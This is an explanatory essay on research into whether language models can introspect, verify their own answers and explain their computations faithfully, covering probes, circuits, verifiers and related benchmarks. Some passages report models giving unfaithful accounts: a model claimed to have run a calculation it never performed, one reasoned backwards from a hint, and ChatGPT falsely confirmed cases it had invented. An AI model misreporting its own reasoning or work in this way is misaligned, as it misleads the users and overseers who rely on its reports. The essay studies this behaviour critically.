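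In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) thought this was too generous. If somebody takes your temperature while you are asleep and shows you the thermometer when you wake up, you can correctly say you have a fever, but so could anyone else in the room. They proposed that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could using the same amount of computation or less.

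In one experiment, researchers asked four models from OpenAI and Google to write a factual sentence, a crazy sentence, or simply a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). They varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0 to 2. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after writing a factual one. In a second experiment, the models judged the temperature behind one another's sentences as well as their own. Their judgements about themselves were no more accurate than other models' guesses, and no better than chance.

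Temperature is hard for a model to detect because the program applies it after the network has calculated the probabilities. A model could in principle notice that it had given low probabilities to some words in its sentence, and another model couldn't check those probabilities exactly. The four models showed no sign of doing this. But the experiment doesn't show whether a model can detect something that does affect its activations, such as whether it has managed to recall a fact.

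### Later results

Researchers have since run similar tests on models' behaviour rather than their correctness, with conflicting results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations helped predict its behaviour more than other models' explanations did, even when the other models were stronger. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's, and found that neither had an advantage in predicting itself.

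Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine kinds of test, such as whether they would give in to a user who disagreed with them. A model's predictions about itself were no better than its predictions about capable AI systems in general. Other models' descriptions of themselves predicted its behaviour at least as well as its own description did. The most advanced models were not detectably different. They sometimes predicted better, but apparently because they knew more about how AI assistants behave.

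That last finding is useful because most of the other experiments used small or fairly old models, and results about language models go out of date quickly. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated tests of 50 well-known claims on 20 more recent models and found that 44% of the effects had largely disappeared. Only three had become stronger, including the tendency of models acting as judges to prefer their own output. A model might therefore have a little private information about what it can recall and still judge its own answers less accurately than an outsider would, because it favours them.

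### Verifiers and verifiers of verifiers

A developer who wants a better judge can train a *verifier*, a program or model that judges the output of another. The predictors that Xiao and colleagues trained are simple verifiers. Their experiment contained a short chain of checks, since the predictors learnt from another language model's grades, and a colleague of the researchers helped to check the grader.

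The Chinese company DeepSeek built a longer chain of checks for mathematical proofs in ordinary language. An answer key isn't enough to check these, since a bad proof can end with a true statement. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a verifier that looks for faults in a proof. It learns at first from human experts' marks on proofs.

A verifier can give the right mark for the wrong reason. Suppose a proof has a gap in line 9. The verifier might miss the gap, invent a mistake in line 3, and give the proof the low mark it deserves. Training that rewards only the mark would also reward the invented mistake. DeepSeek therefore added a second verifier that checks whether the mistakes the first one reports are real, which greatly reduced the number of invented mistakes.

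The second verifier can also make mistakes, and a third could check it, and so on. This is the regress of judgements again. In practice it stops at the human marks, which the developers treat as correct without further verification, although a mathematician can misread a proof.

Later in the training, the human marks drop out. As the proofs became harder to judge, DeepSeek spent more computing power on checking each one and used the results as new training labels, with no human marking. Repeated checks help if their mistakes are independent. If three verifiers each go wrong on one proof in ten, independently of one another, the majority goes wrong on about one in 36. If all three have learnt to overlook the same kind of gap, the majority still goes wrong on one in ten, and the new labels teach the next verifier to overlook it as well. Copies of one model are likely to share some blind spots.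 (A formal proof checker such as Lean avoids this, but only for proofs that someone has written in its language.)

The finished DeepSeek model writes proofs and checks them, and training rewards it for finding and fixing faults in its own proofs before giving a final answer. The model can improve its proofs by checking them, but this ability came from training that began with human judgements about which proofs were good, so it doesn't show that the model has privileged access to its own correctness.

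### Judging research proposals

Mathematicians mostly agree about which proofs are correct, but it is harder to train or test a verifier on questions where experts disagree, such as which of two research projects is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could predict which proposal experienced researchers would prefer in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. It estimates that human experts would choose the preferred proposal about 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%, and the others did no better than chance.

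Most of the work went into getting human scores consistent enough to be worth predicting. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored them, with four assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of others only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After the discussions, the judgements that researchers called strongly confident agreed with those of people outside the discussion 68% of the time.

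For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They treated that researcher's preference as the right answer. The 77% therefore measures how well experts agree on the clearest cases, and is weak evidence of how well they would do on an ordinary pair. The models' scores are also uncertain. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, and even Fable 5's result is only just outside that range.

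Some of the models' mistakes were unrelated to research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on pairs written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

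A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had made enough effort. The researchers had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion for every 15 proposals, or about ten minutes for each. The commenter added that Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and couldn't search the web. The objection is fair if the test is meant to measure the best either could do. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest.

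Models do much better when they can test their ideas. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments, a separate program ran them and reported the results, and the model then decided what to try next. The best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

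The two tests used different models and measured different skills, so the contrast doesn't prove much by itself. But a model in TasteVal that overrates an idea can find out from the next experiment that the idea doesn't work. In TASTE, a model must choose between two proposals before anyone has tried either, and the answer key records only which one a researcher preferred.

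## Explaining how a language model reaches a judgement of correctness

The easiest way to find out how a language model reached a verdict is to ask it. A model that has just accepted "36 + 59 = 95" will readily write an explanation, but "why?" can be a request for two different things, as Anscombe pointed out about human beliefs. *Truthful AI* (2021), a report on AI systems that avoid stating falsehoods, uses the term *rationalising explanation* for one that shows why a statement is rational to believe, for example with evidence or a proof. A *process explanation* describes how the system came to believe the statement, either briefly ("I found it on Wikipedia") or with a full account of its algorithms.

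A model might guess 95 and then write out a correct column addition. The addition would be a good rationalising explanation, and anybody could use it to check the sum, but it would be a false account of how the model got its answer. The machine with the stuck carry cell shows the opposite problem. A faithful explanation of its verdict on "27 + 15 = 32" has to mention the stuck cell, and so gives no reason to believe the verdict. Rationalising explanations help with certification, while description and derivation require process explanations.

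### More text of the same kind

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that models don't give process explanations. A process explanation would draw on the weights, activations or training data behind an answer. Sarkar argues that if the model has no access to these, its explanation can't reflect them. When a user asks a model to explain its answer, the program runs the model again to predict one piece of text after another, as it did for the answer. Asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt may make the answer more coherent, but the explanation is still only predicted text. Sarkar calls such texts *exoplanations* because they come from outside the process they seem to explain.

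In one of Sarkar's examples, lawyers in New York filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were and that legal databases contained them. The lawyers wanted confirmation more than an explanation of the process, but the confirmation came from the same program that had made the mistake. Sarkar thinks exoplanations can still help users think critically about an answer, provided the program displays a warning that it can't explain its own behaviour.

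Sarkar is right about how a model writes its explanations, but they could still be accurate. People can describe digestion correctly without observing their own stomachs, and a model might similarly have learnt how models like it usually work. A model also has components called *attention heads*, which carry information from the activations at earlier places in a text to later ones. When it explains an answer further down the same conversation, it can therefore use activations from the question and the answer as well as the text. Experiments are needed to show whether it uses them in a way that makes the explanation faithful.

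### How a model added 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers looked for *features*, which are patterns of activation they could link to a recognisable idea, such as a number ending in 9. They then traced how the features affected one another while the model added 36 and 59.

The model worked on the sum in two ways at once. One group of features estimated the size of the total, and led to a feature for "near 92". Another group worked out the last digit, using a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. This led to a feature for totals ending in 5. Together, the two results gave 95.

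When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This is the schoolbook method that the sum-checker uses. The researchers also traced how the model produced the 95 in this longer conversation, and found the same features as before. They suggest that the model learnt to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing the sums.

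The model's explanation succeeds as a rationalising explanation because it proves that 36 and 59 make 95, but it fails as a process explanation because it doesn't describe how the model reached that answer.

The researchers also tested their account by changing the activations. The feature for endings 6 and 9 was active when the model was completing a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began around 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the volume's year, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for endings 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

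A model's written reasoning can match its actual computation on one problem and not on another. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, researchers found features for the intermediate step the model had written down, taking the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, the model wrote that it had run a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

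This method partly describes the model's computation, and one can derive 95 from "near 92" and "ends in 5". But Anthropic warns that even on short prompts the method captures only a fraction of the computation, and that some of what it finds may come from the tools rather than the model. The method also doesn't show that the answer is correct, which the researchers knew because they could do the addition themselves.

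### Explanations that predict other answers

Tracing features takes hours of work even for a short prompt. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests explanations without looking inside the model, on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will answer similar questions.

Suppose a model reads a description of a patient, judges that the patient has heart disease, and explains why. A second model, the predictor, sees this answer and a description of another patient who differs in one or two respects. It predicts what the first model will decide about the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

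score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If the explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, they provide 9 of the 30 missing points, so the score is 30%.

The researchers used five predictors to test 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations helped the predictors on average, with scores from 11.0% to 36.5% and accuracy gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. But 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

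Models sometimes give different answers to the same question, which limits how well anyone can predict them. For Qwen3-32B, a perfect predictor would have scored 77.8%, but the actual score was 35.6%, so most of the shortfall from 100% had other causes.

To test whether a model's own explanations are special, the researchers replaced them with explanations from models of other families that had given the same answer. The table shows the average scores for the three strongest models in each family.

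| Model family | Model's own explanations | Other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations did better than the outside models' in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. This is good evidence that the explanations contain information about the particular model that wrote them. It is weaker evidence of privileged access, because each outside model was explaining its own answer, which happened to match the first model's. An outside model given many of the first model's answers might have explained them just as well.

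A high score also doesn't guarantee that an explanation describes how the model actually works. Someone who believed that Claude adds in columns and carries, as taught in school, would correctly predict its answer to every sum it gets right, so that explanation would score very well. The test measures how well an explanation helps an observer predict a model's verdicts, whether or not it describes the mechanism that produces them. It gives as much credit for predicting a model's wrong diagnosis as for predicting a right one.

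### Training models to explain themselves

If models explain themselves badly because nothing in their training rewarded faithful explanations, more training might help. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used outside tools to collect facts about what happens inside a model, then trained models to state such facts in words. They asked three kinds of question:

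- What sort of text makes a given feature active?
- If an activation from "Rome is the capital of" replaces the matching one from "Paris is the capital of", does the model's answer change, and to what?
- If a multiple-choice question loses its hint, such as "Hint: B", does the model's answer change, and to what?

The next table shows how often three models correctly predicted both whether Qwen3-8B's answer would change and what it would become.

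| Model giving the explanation | Replacing an activation | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The untrained model did about as badly as Sarkar would expect. It predicted in only 8.6% of cases that the hint would make a difference, although the researchers had chosen questions where it did in about half the cases. But the trained model's explanations in words matched the facts much more often, so the failure isn't inevitable.

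It is less clear what gives Qwen its advantage over Llama. *Would this change your answer?*, which trained the same two models on a similar task, found no advantage for either in predicting itself. The results for features suggest that a model can describe another model's features as well as its own if their activations are similar. Li and colleagues inserted each feature of Llama-3.1-8B into the explaining model as if it were a word. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 for its descriptions, while the slightly older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9, or 74.1 if the researchers first trained a translation between the two models' activations.

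Training changed the explaining model's weights but not those of the model it described. Even the trained Qwen was therefore describing Qwen as it was before training, so strictly speaking, none of these models explains itself.

The method lets people get descriptions without running the tools each time, and answers about the effects of changes can support parts of a derivation. But the tools provided the standard for a correct explanation, and Li and colleagues say people should still check important explanations against more rigorous methods.

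### Why a model can add and still miss a mistake

These studies concern answers and explanations in general. When a machine judges its own answers, the most important mechanism is the one that produces the words "correct" and "incorrect". Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues studied this mechanism in *The Validation Gap* (2025), using four small models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights.

The four models judged whether short solutions such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples" were valid. The solutions were tested in pairs, one with an error and one without. When only one of the two totals in a solution was wrong, Qwen-2.5-1.5B judged about 60% of the pairs correctly, and the other models between 86% and 99%. When both totals had the same error, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", Qwen-2.5-1.5B judged only about 12% correctly, and the others also did poorly. Yet all four always gave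 the right total when asked to complete the sum themselves.

To find the components responsible, the researchers used a faster approximation of *activation patching*, which takes too long to apply to every component. In activation patching, an engineer saves a component's activations from one text and inserts them while the model reads another. If the verdict changes, the component helps to cause it. The researchers found a *circuit*, a small part of the network that carries out most of the computation for a task. Less than 0.1% of the connections were enough to reproduce the models' average performance.

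The circuit relied on attention heads that the researchers call *consistency heads*, which respond strongly when the digits of the two totals match. All the totals lay between 10 and 19, so only the second digits could differ. These heads compare the two totals with each other, such as 16 with 16, but compare neither with the sum 5 + 8. When the researchers gave six of these heads activations from a text with only one wrong total, they could change the model's verdict on a text where both totals were wrong.

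This explains how the models could miss the error, but not why they failed to use the right total, which they could calculate. A probe trained to find that total succeeded only in the higher layers, while the consistency heads are in the lower and middle layers. The models therefore make the comparison before the right total is fully represented. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this by adding an activation from layer 22 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B to layer 1, and reported an improvement of around 81% in detecting double errors.

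Like the machine with the stuck carry cell, these models pass consistency tests while making mistakes. Unlike that machine, which never has the right total anywhere, they do compute it, but too late for the check to use it.

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found that, in one kind of arithmetic, probes could find the correct result inside the model in 56.8% of the cases where it gave a wrong answer. Some layers tended to spoil correct results from the previous layer, and removing one of them raised multiplication accuracy from 90.4% to 92.9%.

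*The Validation Gap* covers only small models and sums of two single digits. Training can also reduce the weakness. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training in checking made even small models much more accurate at judging their own solutions. They also became good at judging other models' solutions, which suggests that they had learnt to check solutions in general rather than to consult information available only to them.

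### Switching a verdict on and off

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a model that checks its answers against a target number. They trained it to reach the target by combining given numbers, such as making 28 from 20, 14 and 40. The model writes out one attempt after another. After 40 + 14 − 20 = 34 it writes "not 28", and after 40 × 14 ÷ 20 = 28 it writes "this works".

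The researchers trained probes on the activations just before the model wrote its verdict. In most layers, the probes could distinguish successful attempts from failures more than 90% of the time. Each probe defines a direction, a particular way of changing many activations together. Moving the activations in the direction for success could make the model write that it had found a solution when it hadn't, and moving them the other way could make it reject a correct one.

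Lee and colleagues also found 33 attention heads, out of 576, that attend to the target number in the question. Disabling as few as three was enough to stop the model from recognising its solutions. Other ways of choosing the heads gave different sets that also worked, so they describe the three as a critical component rather than the whole circuit.

These experiments give strong evidence about what causes the model's verdict, but they don't show that the verdict is correct, since a researcher can make the model write "this works" after an attempt that missed the target.

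### A signal after the answer

The question in that task includes the target number, so the model can check its answer against it, which it can't do with a trivia question. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, gave Gemma 3 27B about 7,000 trivia questions, then showed it each question with its own answer and asked whether the answer was correct. It accepted 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

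The researchers trained a probe on the activations at the line break immediately after the answer, before the model had read the request to check it. The probe predicted whether the model would accept the answer with an AUC of 0.986. The best predictor without the activations used the model's stated confidence, the probability it had given to the words of the answer, and whether the answer was right, and had an AUC of 0.908. For wrong answers alone, the probe's AUC was 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the other predictor.

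To find out whether the model uses this signal, the researchers replaced the representation of the answer's words with averages, which removed nearly all of the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original activation at the line break, in one middle layer, brought back about 74% of that ability. Disabling the line break alone had no effect, apparently because the last word of the answer carries the same information. A probe could also predict the verdict from the activation just after the line break, but restoring that activation had no effect. Probes can therefore find information that plays no part in the verdict, so it is important to also run experiments that change the activations.

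These results are evidence that a model can draw on more than words when it assesses an answer. They don't show that it remembers how it produced the answer, because it was rereading the answer in a new prompt. Kumaran and colleagues think the signal comes from judging how well the finished answer fits the question. They compare this to recognising that a name is wrong after failing to recall the right one. A model that reported the signal faithfully would be assessing the answer, not explaining how it produced it.

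The signal also weakly predicts whether the model can correct itself. When the model changed a wrong answer, a probe predicted with an AUC of 0.614 whether the new answer would be right, while the model's stated confidence and other outward signs did no better than chance. Giving the model a second attempt at every question raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%.

The AUC of 0.986 is for predicting the model's verdicts, not the truth. Since the model accepts most of its own mistakes, a probe that predicts its verdicts almost perfectly will usually accept those mistakes too.

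### Accounting for the wrong verdicts

Someone might explain the machine with the stuck carry cell by saying that it compares the number in the sum with the true total. This explanation describes the task well but leaves out the fault, so it predicts all 1,810 of the machine's correct verdicts on single-digit sums and none of the 90 wrong ones.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues found in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) that circuits often have the same defect. One of their tasks uses sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The small model GPT-2 usually gets this right, and earlier researchers had identified a circuit of 26 attention heads that does the task. Zhang and colleagues tested this circuit and three found by automatic methods, replacing all activations outside each circuit with their averages. The circuits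 made the same choice as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the sentences it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Choosing between the two names at random would have reproduced about half of the model's errors, whereas the circuits gave the right answer on most of the sentences the model got wrong.

The researchers found missing parts of the original circuit and added attention heads at 63 places. They tested the enlarged circuit on 26,000 new sentences, of which the model got 225 wrong. The enlarged circuit reproduced about 169 of these errors, compared with 32 for the original circuit, and its agreement with the model's right answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. About a quarter of the errors remained unexplained. Zhang and colleagues regard reproducing errors as a necessary but not sufficient test of an explanation.

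This is a reason for caution about the circuit in *The Validation Gap*, because Bertolazzi and colleagues identified it using only examples that the models had judged correctly. But their account of the consistency heads has passed a similar test. It implies that the models would miss an error that appears in both totals, and they usually did.

### Where the labels come from

A researcher can call a pattern of activation a "correctness signal" only after comparing it with answers that somebody already knows to be correct. Bertolazzi and colleagues themselves put the errors into the sums, Lee and colleagues could check each attempt by arithmetic, and Kumaran and colleagues had an answer key for the trivia questions. The probe that predicts whether Gemma will accept an answer doesn't need a key, because it can learn from the model's own yes or no. But researchers could not have found out that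 the model was accepting 68% of its mistakes without an answer key.

A researcher could try to do without labels by looking for a direction in the model's activations that gives opposite values to every statement and its negation. The reverse direction would pass the same test, so the researcher still needs at least one statement whose truth is already known to tell which end means "true". Even then, the direction might track what most people believe.

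A correctness signal would be most useful for questions that people can't yet answer, which are also the hardest to label. An engineer can instead train a probe on easy sums and apply it to hard ones, or train it on settled history and apply it to disputed history. Tests on intermediate cases can give some reason to trust the probe, but they also need answers from a source other than the probe.
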